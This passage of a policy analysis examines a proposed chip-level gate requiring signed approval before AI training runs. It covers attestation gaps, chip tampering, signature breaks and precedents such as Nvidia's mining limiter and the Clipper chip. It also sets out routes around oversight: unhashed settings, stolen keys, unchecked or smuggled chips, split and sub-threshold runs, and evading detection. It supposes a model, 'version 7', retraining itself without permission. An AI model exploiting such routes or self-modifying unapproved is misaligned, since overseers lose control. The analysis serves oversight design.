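An attestation can be genuine and still mislead an inspector if its hash leaves out something that affects the run. Suppose the approved training script reads the location of its tasks from a setting that the chip does not hash. The company could point the setting to other tasks, and the attestation would still match the token. The MIRI post describes such gaps as perhaps the most likely failure. The security firm Trail of Bits also emphasised them when it audited WhatsApp's system for running AI models privately.

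The hash must also correspond to code that the oversight body has read. An auditor can check this by building the program from its source code and comparing the hashes. But many programs come out slightly different with each build, so developers would have to fix the version of every tool and library involved.

Even a complete hash describes only the protected region that produced the report. The same server could run another protected machine with different software, and neither would have information about the other. The MIRI post gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs where 1% of the computing, equivalent to 100 GPUs, goes unreported. That would be enough to finish version 7's run in about ten days. The post suggests combining several checks, such as power readings, network meters and surprise challenges that a GPU can answer quickly only if it holds the declared weights.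 Its author knows of no settled design that would account for all the computing, even in a data centre that inspectors know about.

The author nevertheless considers auditing hardware the biggest problem. An outsider can't confirm that a finished chip matches its design, and the design, supply chain and manufacturing process are usually secret. An inspector could watch the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspector. Open designs would help because outsiders can examine them for flaws, but outsiders would still need evidence that the factory built the published design. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for roots of trust, and some commercial products already use open designs of this kind.

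Intel, AMD and Nvidia issue the certificates that make attestations believable, so each could certify a key that belongs to no real chip. All three companies are American, so China, for example, would have to trust them not to do this for the US government. One possible remedy is to derive each key from tiny random variations in the chip. Ansari mentions the same technique as a way to identify chips but says its security and feasibility need more research.

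### Visible tampering and inspection

Ansari responds to the physical attacks by arguing that the gate can work without an unbreakable chip, as long as cheating is more expensive than compliance for companies and other non-state groups, and a state's tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The argument is strongest when cheating requires altering thousands of chips one at a time.

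Inspections can detect tampering only if the attack leaves a visible mark and inspectors examine enough machines. Ensuring a visible mark may require a seal around the whole server or an enclosure like flexHEG's that destroys its keys when somebody breaks in. If a company has tampered with ten of its 1,000 chips and inspectors examine 100 at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming they always recognise tampering. If the company has tampered with only one chip, the chance is 10%.

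If version 8 is encrypted when it leaves the training chips, a key stolen from one chip could unlock it for use anywhere. But the company might need keys from most of the 1,000 chips to falsify the records of a whole run. Inspections are therefore better at enforcing a limit on large runs than at preventing unauthorized use of one finished model. They also happen after the tampering, so version 8 might already be in use when an inspector finds the broken seal.

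*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. No published test shows that inspectors could reliably spot an altered AI server.

### Signatures that may need replacing

A flaw in the mathematics of the signatures would be worse than a broken chip. A signature is secure only because nobody can work out the private key from the public key in a practical amount of time. If somebody found a shortcut, they could forge an approval token for any run. Every chip would accept it, and inspectors would find no damage. The forger could also backdate closing attestations, which would undermine the records of earlier runs.

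This danger became less remote on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming mistake won't fix them. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break many of today's signatures.

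The companies have not said which methods are affected, how much computing an attack would take, or whether it would allow forged signatures. They are also withholding their techniques and the exact dates of the discoveries. They now plan to move to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which suggests that they take the findings seriously. The *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argue in their statement that slowing such research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

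Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the agency's warning that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The gate's chips would have this problem because Petrie's security blocks use elliptic-curve signatures, a common type that quantum computers could break, and their public key is part of the wiring. NIST plans to phase out elliptic-curve methods by 2030, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. On the estimates given earlier, chips with new licensing hardware would not be widespread by then.

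Designers could choose a post-quantum method from the start. Slides by Stern (2026) list the methods approved for US national security systems, including ML-DSA for general signatures and LMS or XMSS for firmware. LMS and XMSS rely on hash functions, which the gate needs anyway, but each key can make only a limited number of signatures. They would therefore suit occasional approval tokens better than the 10 million licences that Petrie's blocks would need for each renewal. Post-quantum signatures also tend to be larger, so the estimate of 40,000 transistors per block would probably rise.

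Newer signature methods may not last either. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that independent reviewers found the attack falls far short of breaking the standard in its present form. Anthropic said the result still lowered its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics. A few months earlier, NIST had dropped HAWK, a candidate signature method, after an Anthropic model found a way to weaken it. The AI system that the gate restricts may therefore be a capable attacker itself.

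The chips would need a way to replace their signature method without a new chip, but the instruction to replace it must be signed. If the only method on the chip has failed, an attacker can forge that instruction and install their own key. A safer chip would require two signatures based on different mathematics, in line with the reviewers' advice to combine unrelated methods. If one method failed, the other would still prevent forgeries while the oversight body replaced the broken one.

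This would take more memory and processing. It would also lose part of the security of fixing the key in the wiring, because whoever controlled the updates could replace the public key and then approve any run. The oversight body should therefore require at least as many key-holders to approve an update as to approve a training run.

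## Experience with chip locks and chip tracking already in use

Laboratory attacks show what a skilled team can do to a chip, but not how many owners will try to defeat a restriction or what happens when it applies to thousands of customers. Companies and governments have used several such restrictions since the 1960s. None of them controls AI training, so each is evidence about only part of the gate.

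### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The gate needs a reliable record of which chips exist, where they are and what firmware they run. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from Nvidia, already supplies some of this information. A customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia. Nvidia says the readings include each GPU's power use, temperature, workload and errors. The program can't change any settings.

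The service also checks each GPU's attestation of its firmware and configuration, once a day or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The service can monitor older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, but doesn't attest them.

Nvidia has said less about how the service finds a chip's location. Shortly before its release, an Nvidia official said that it would use delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers, according to TRT World. The general method uses "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the landmark measures the time between the two. Because no signal can travel faster than light, this time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

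greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within a 5-millisecond round trip, it must be within about 500 kilometres of the landmark. A reply over fibre from Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

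*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a paper from June 2026, points out that a dishonest owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. Each extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 kilometres, so precision depends on having a landmark nearby. The paper's method placed one chip to within 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense, and another to within 298 kilometres where they were sparse.

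The chip must sign its reply, because otherwise any computer near the landmark could answer in its place. Someone who extracted the chip's signing key could still fake the reply from such a computer, so location checks have the same weakness as other attestations.

Delay-based location checks are cheap, however. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that a rudimentary delay-based system has already worked on H100 chips.

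### From a voluntary tool to a condition of sale

When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it said that use was optional and that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. During 2026, it began requiring some customers to use the service. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the service, so they could show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

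The figure shows that daily monitoring is practical on a large scale, although one very large data centre can contain that many GPUs. It doesn't show how well the service detects smuggling. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and didn't explain how auditors would verify locations.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on chips, and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it, according to Newsroom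 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but the requirement Nvidia announced later that month makes it more believable. The association's doubts may also reflect Nvidia's commercial interests. Sources told CBS News that Nvidia's general counsel had helped direct the association's lobbying (*Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*). It is still uncertain whether tracking would work against an owner who wants to hide a chip.

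The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, suggests how such an owner might behave. US authorities are investigating the company over suspected smuggling of chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended Megaspeed, saying Nvidia had counted every one of its GPUs there. In December, he told a Senate committee that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections had been blocked, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

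Ending sales pressures a customer that wants more chips but does not affect the chips it already has. The Chip Security Act has the same limit, since it would locate chips without disabling them, according to Infobae. Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but does not approve what they do. During version 7's run, it could confirm that the 1,000 GPUs were genuine and in the declared country, but it could not identify or stop their work. The attestation check might happen only once during the run. An oversight body could use the service to help compile the chip list in an approval token, but it would be relying on Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies being monitored.

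### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has also tried to restrict what its chips compute. In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of its gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which involved repeating a particular calculation for a reward. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available to gamers and sell miners a separate product, so it added a limiter that detected this calculation and cut its speed by about half, without slowing games. Nvidia said a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that operates the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

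| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the first card with the limiter |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally releases a driver without it |
| May 2021 | Nvidia extends an improved limiter to more cards |
| August 2021 | Mining software reaches 70% of full speed |
| Early May 2022 | Mining software reaches full speed on most of the limited cards |
| Later in May 2022 | Mining software reaches 90% on the last two models |

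NiceHash, a company that sells mining software, made both breakthroughs on the improved limiter. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that outside testers confirmed the full unlock. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) dates the announcement to 7 May 2022, about a year after Nvidia extended the limiter. NiceHash partly unlocked the last two models within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Harmer (2022) describes in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* how all three versions of the limiter had failed at least partly by 19 May, about 15 months after the first launch.

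Miners had a strong motive to remove the limiter, because doing so roughly doubled a card's earnings. They also needed no skill. NiceHash found a way to do it without opening the chip, and its customers only had to download a program.

The limiter had to distinguish Ethereum mining from other computations, and miners could change how they carried it out. A gate that stopped only training would face the same problem, and training is much more varied than Ethereum mining. Petrie's licences avoid this problem only because they cover all of a chip's work.

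Second, the accidental release shows that a restriction can fail without an attacker. The cards accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia. A single flawed firmware release could remove the token check in the same way.

The comparison is less fair in other ways. The limiter protected a sales strategy, and Nvidia still earned money when a miner bought a gaming card. A government that treated unapproved self-modification as a serious danger would presumably spend more on the lock and could prosecute people who removed it. Gamers and miners also kept the cards at home, where nobody could inspect them.

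### Intel's paid chip features

Intel has sold processors with some features switched off and charged customers to switch them on. In 2010 it began selling a $50 upgrade card for a cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6951. The buyer entered a code from the card, and software enabled more cache memory and a feature that lets each core handle two tasks at once. Many customers disliked paying to use parts of a chip they already owned, and Intel dropped the scheme in 2011.

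A later programme, Intel On Demand, is technically much closer to the gate. Intel introduced it with server processors in 2023, mainly for built-in circuits that speed up work such as encryption and data compression. The documentation for the Linux operating system describes how it works:

1. The customer loads a certificate into permanent memory on the processor.
2. The customer then loads a signed activation file.
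3. The processor uses the certificate to check the file.
4. If the file is valid, the processor changes its configuration, and the feature becomes fully available after a restart.

The processor can also produce certificates that record its state and how much the customer has used a feature. A commercial chip can therefore already check a signed permission, act on it and report on its use. But like Petrie's licences, the permission does not specify a particular computation, which an approval token would have to do.

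Nobody is publicly known to have forged an activation file. This is encouraging, but it may be because customers had little reason to try rather than because the lock is strong. A business that wanted faster encryption could pay Intel or buy a different processor, and forging a file would have risked a lawsuit to save a modest sum. A developer that the oversight body has turned down can't buy approval elsewhere, and version 8 might be worth far more to it than any of these features were to Intel's customers.

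### The Clipper chip

In 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, an attempt to put a compliance check in equipment that private citizens would own. The chip encrypted telephone calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen.

Investigators had to know which key to request, so each chip sent an extra block of data at the start of a call, containing the chip's identity and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. The receiving chip checked this block and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed. In principle, this meant people couldn't use the encryption without also giving investigators a way in.

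In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the check was too weak. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find, by trial and error, a false block that passed. The receiving chip would accept the call, but investigators would get nothing useful from the block. The search was too slow to be convenient for live telephone calls but was practical for stored messages.

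The hardware correctly carried out its check, but the check proved too little, so Blaze could get past it without breaking the encryption or opening the chip. An approval token with a modern signature would not have this defect, because guessing a valid signature would take an impossible number of attempts. But any of the gate's other checks could also prove too little. For example, an attestation's hash might leave out the setting that locates the training tasks.

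Few people outside the government bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years. Customers could choose other encryption products to which the government had no key. Nvidia now cites Clipper as a reason not to put kill switches or backdoors in its GPUs, arguing that they create a single point of failure and reduce trust. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its argument fits some designs better than others. Clipper gave the government access to private conversations, but a chip could check an approval token without revealing the developer's data. Customers abroad may not accept this distinction, though. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether location tracking could serve as a backdoor, according to TRT World.

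### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The locks on US nuclear weapons have a better record. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Some of these weapons were on allied bases or aircraft with few American guards, and officials worried that allied troops, a thief or a rogue officer might use one without permission. The lock, called a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code held by higher commanders. Later versions also stop accepting codes after a few wrong attempts.

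Nobody is publicly known to have armed a US nuclear weapon by defeating its lock, but nobody is known to have stolen one either, so the locks have probably never faced a determined attacker with plenty of time. Much of the protection has come from guards, fences and alarms. A developer subject to the gate would have its chips in its own building for years, with time to attack their locks.

The US government owned the weapons and wanted the locks to work. It designed the locks as part of the weapons, controlled the codes and could replace an old model when a better one was ready. It didn't have to convince a rival that the locks were genuine, whereas an oversight body would if American and Chinese developers used the same type of chip.

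Even so, the weapons' operators did not always welcome the locks, because a missing code could delay a wartime launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied using such a code. If Blair was right, the lock worked, but the people in charge of it had made it useless. An approving body under pressure to keep up with foreign developers could do something similar by signing every request.

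### Why some locks held

| Restriction | Did the owner want it to work? | Who guarded the units? | Could one break defeat many units? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Some owners did | The owners | Yes, if it affected a whole chip generation | Too early to tell |
| Mining limiter | Miners did not | Nobody | Yes, through a download | Largely defeated in 15 months |
| Intel's paid features | No, but the gain from cheating was small | The owners | Yes, if the signing key leaked | No publicly known forgery |
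| Clipper chip | Mostly not | Nobody | Yes, because every chip had the same weak check | Defective and little used |
| Nuclear weapon locks | Yes | The lock's owner | Only with access to the weapons | No publicly known bypass |

Whether the owner wants the system to work seems to matter most. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. Google has no reason to deceive that system, so even a fairly weak one is useful. A developer that feared its own model could support the gate for similar reasons. If version 7 tried to retrain itself without permission, the company would want the chips to stop it. But the same company might try to defeat the gate if it wanted version 8 and the oversight body had refused.

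The number of units matters mainly because it spreads the cost of finding a break. If a method costs C to develop and c to apply to each chip, then the cost per chip for N chips is

C / N + c

Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop. If a million miners can use it by downloading a program, that is $10 per miner. If only version 7's developer can use it, and altering each of the 1,000 chips costs another $1,000, the total is $11 million, or $11,000 per chip. The run uses only $48,000 of computing, so the company would not spend $11 million just to save the cost of a legal run. But it might pay that much for a model that the oversight body had forbidden, and it could use the altered chips again.

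Designers can raise c by giving every chip a different secret and requiring physical work on each one, as Petrie's security blocks are meant to do. These measures help little if the flaw is in shared firmware or in the check itself, because a software change can then defeat every chip at almost no extra cost. The mining limiter and the Clipper chip both failed this way.

Guarding makes each attack harder and gives inspectors a chance to notice it. Guards for the gate would have to work for somebody other than the developer, as the American guards on allied bases did. That might be practical at a limited number of large data centres, but not for every gaming card and old server that could run a small fine-tune.

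## Measurements of computing power the gate would not reach

Even if the cryptographic check were unbreakable, a developer could avoid the gate by training on chips without it, or by keeping a run too small for any rule to cover. How much self-modification this would allow depends on how many chips lack the check and how much computing power a useful change needs.

Because chips differ in speed, estimates usually count H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks AI computing, divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100e. The speeds come from data sheets, and real performance can differ. Version 7's run would occupy 1,000 chips of roughly H100 speed for a day, so a million H100e could do about a thousand such runs a day if they did nothing else.

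### Chips already sold

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only about 12 to 16 million of those H100 equivalents were running, because new chips take three to six months to install. None of these chips requires an approval token. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the running total, so a gate on only those five would miss the rest.

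The total has grown a great deal since then. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million H100e that year. If sales grew at the same 2.5-fold rate in 2026, buyers would add about 33 million more, for a total of roughly 50 million. This extrapolation is crude, and even the estimates of past sales could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

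If every new chip had the check and the stock kept tripling each year, the older chips would make up a third of the total after one year and a twenty-seventh after three. A developer that relied on them would fall far behind the leaders in computing power. But until they wore out, fifty million H100e of older chips could still carry out 50,000 runs the size of version 7's every day, however many new chips were added.

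These figures are an upper limit on what somebody could buy, rent or divert. Most owners of these chips have no interest in self-modifying AI, and many of the chips run software that selects advertisements or answers customers' questions. A firmware update could add a licence check to some of them, though an owner who wanted to avoid the gate would presumably refuse it.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling under US export controls shows how many AI chips can disappear while authorities are looking for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100 equivalents to China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), or 3% of the world's stock.

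The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 GPUs, although Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

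The second adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, but says the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The 25% estimate draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 the ranges were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The two methods give central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, but this agreement is only mildly reassuring because each method's 90% range spans about a factor of ten. Customs records provide some separate support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

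A smuggled chip with a built-in check would still require a token in its new country, so smuggling alone would not defeat the gate as it defeats an export ban. But the chips smuggled so far have no such check, and the owners of future ones could attack the check where no inspector would see the damage.

### Chips made outside the regime

A country that stayed out of the agreement could make chips without the check. China's leading chip maker is Huawei, and one of Huawei's largest sites is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Its chips are about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

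Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in November 2026 Horinger had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The ratio changes quickly. Epoch AI also gives a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1.475 million H100e, which would put Horinger at 5.5%. Horinger should reach about 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

Horinger is small compared with the frontier, but at the speed assumed for version 7's chips, it could carry out 81 such runs at once, or a single run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in less than four days.

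Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of the necessary memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese companies have made more ambitious claims. Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes a site at an undisclosed location with about six times Horinger's power, but points out that China can build such a site much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

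Estimates of China's total computing power depend on what they include. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.9 million H100e inside the country at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts 4.6 million in late 2026, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it on US-designed chips. The other 3 million or so would be on chips that an American licensing rule could not reach even in principle.

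The pools in the table overlap, and no single developer could use all of one.

| Chips without the check | Estimate in H100e | Uncertainty | Runs like version 7's per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 20 million | About 1.5 times either way | 20,000 |
| Available to China in late 2026 | 4.6 million | Depends on whether rented chips count | 4,600 |
| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 660 |
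| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | Power estimates usually within 1.4 times | 81 |

### Training across distant sites

A developer could also spread one run over many small sites. This is difficult because chips normally exchange corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, the corrections take up 20 gigabytes. An internet link that carries 125 megabytes per second would need 160 seconds to send them. If the computation for each step took 10 seconds, the chips would spend 94% of their time waiting.

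Sites usually solve this by each training their own copy of the model for several hundred steps before averaging their weights. If they exchanged weights every 500 steps, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, losing about 3% of their time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from each step.

Older papers report models of up to 10 billion weights trained this way. Larger models are probably feasible, since the same arithmetic applies to them. For a model with 405 billion weights, each exchange would transfer 810 gigabytes. This would take about 11 minutes over a link ten times as fast, and exchanging every six hours would keep the lost time to 3%. Each site would still need enough memory for a complete copy of the model and the training software's working data, or roughly 100 H100s. Scattered gaming cards could not train such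 a model by this method, but a few dozen ordinary server rooms might be enough.

A run like version 7's is easier than most to split across separate sites because much of its computing goes into writing solutions to programming tasks. Each site can write solutions independently and send them to the others as text.

Rules that define a cluster by its network can miss training spread across sites altogether. Ansari cites a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, that required reporting of clusters with more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Sites joined by 10-gigabit links would not have counted as one cluster, whatever their combined computing power.

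### Runs too small for the rules

The best-known legal size limit is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold stays fixed until regulators change it, while the computing power behind leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. Some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That would exempt developers whose models are no longer exceptional, but it would also allow more self-modification below the threshold.

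A common rule of thumb shows how much room there already is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Each token costs about two operations per weight to process and another four to work out the corrections. Suppose version 7 has 405 billion weights. The 10 trillion words of its original training are about 13 trillion tokens, and the 100 million words in the 50,000 tasks are about 130 million. The calculations are

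original training: 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

one pass of fine-tuning: 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.3 × 10<sup>8</sup>) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP

The fine-tune takes 1/100,000 as much computing power. Version 7's full run uses an amount between the two because the model first writes and tests many new solutions.

| Run | FLOP | Share of the EU threshold | Time on 100 chips |
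|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the 50,000 tasks | 3.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.003% | 2.2 hours |
| Version 7's full run | 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.35% | 10 days |
| Original training | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 320% | 25 years |

Version 7 could therefore fine-tune itself about 30,000 times before the additional computing reached 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A single pass would also fall below the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That lower limit would be hard to enforce, because 100 chips can reach it in about three days.

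*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, identifies four loopholes, including fine-tuning and the reuse of larger models. In distillation, for example, a small model trains on a large model's answers and acquires some of its abilities. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of such answers would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. A rule that counted only the small model's own training would leave out the computing used to train the large model.

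The Institute for Progress says distillation is a key reason leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones, although the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training. China has rejected US accusations that its developers carry out distillation aggressively and maliciously. If the think tank is right, a large disadvantage in computing power leads to only a fairly short delay.

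The third loophole is model expansion, in which a developer adds layers or weights to a trained model and continues training instead of training a larger one from scratch. Rules can close this loophole by adding up the computing power used to train every ancestor model, provided the developer can't hide where the weights came from.

The last is extra computation at the time of use. Suppose version 7 solves one kind of programming task on 20% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and tests each answer, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. The weights haven't changed, so a gate on training has nothing to check. But the correct answers can then become training data, as they do in version 7's run.

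### Starting from a published model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. The best of these models are only some months behind the best closed ones. Such comparisons leave out unreleased models and usually rely on benchmark scores, which may miss weaknesses that appear in longer work.

Published models would weaken the gate even if they lagged the frontier by six months. A group with 100 uncontrolled chips could start from a published model, close to the frontier, and would need computing power only for its changes, because someone else has already paid for the large training run. An oversight body could put the model's hash on a list, but chips without the check could run the model anyway, and the body couldn't recall the copies.

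By holding back a closed model, a gate could also slow open-weight developers if they depend on distilling the newest closed models. It would not affect models already published, and it would do little to slow developers that can make progress without distilling.

### Finding runs that nobody declares

Detecting AI training from usage records could narrow some of these gaps. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that learn to sort jobs using such records, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The data came from a research computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where nobody was trying to fool the classifiers. Their accuracy falls when a developer divides the work among several providers.

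Even 95% accuracy may be too low when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are hidden training and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It finds 95 of the hidden runs but also flags 495 legitimate jobs, so about five in six alarms are false. The classifier also can't distinguish an approved training run from an unapproved one.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are and add up each customer's chip-hours, with a warning when the total reaches a level well below the legal threshold. A customer could respond by opening accounts with several companies. The companies would have to share records to notice this, and a developer using its own chips would not appear in those records.

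Power readings have similar limits. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, but a climate simulation can draw power just as steadily. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

Satellite images are good for measuring large sites once somebody has found them. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI judged that one building at Horinger was running because the images showed coloured streaks in its cooling fans, which indicate movement, and cars parked outside. Where analysts could check estimates based on cooling equipment against other evidence, the estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the expected value, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

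Finding the sites is harder. Epoch AI's database covered 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The rest may be missing only because the database concentrates on large, recent sites. But researchers usually learn of a site from announcements, news reports or other databases before they examine images of it, and an operator seeking secrecy would avoid publicity. Standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

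Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 48,000 H100e and could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in six days. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site would hold about 118,000 H100e and need two and a half days. Version 7's run would draw about one or two megawatts, so a satellite search for large data centres would have little chance of finding it.

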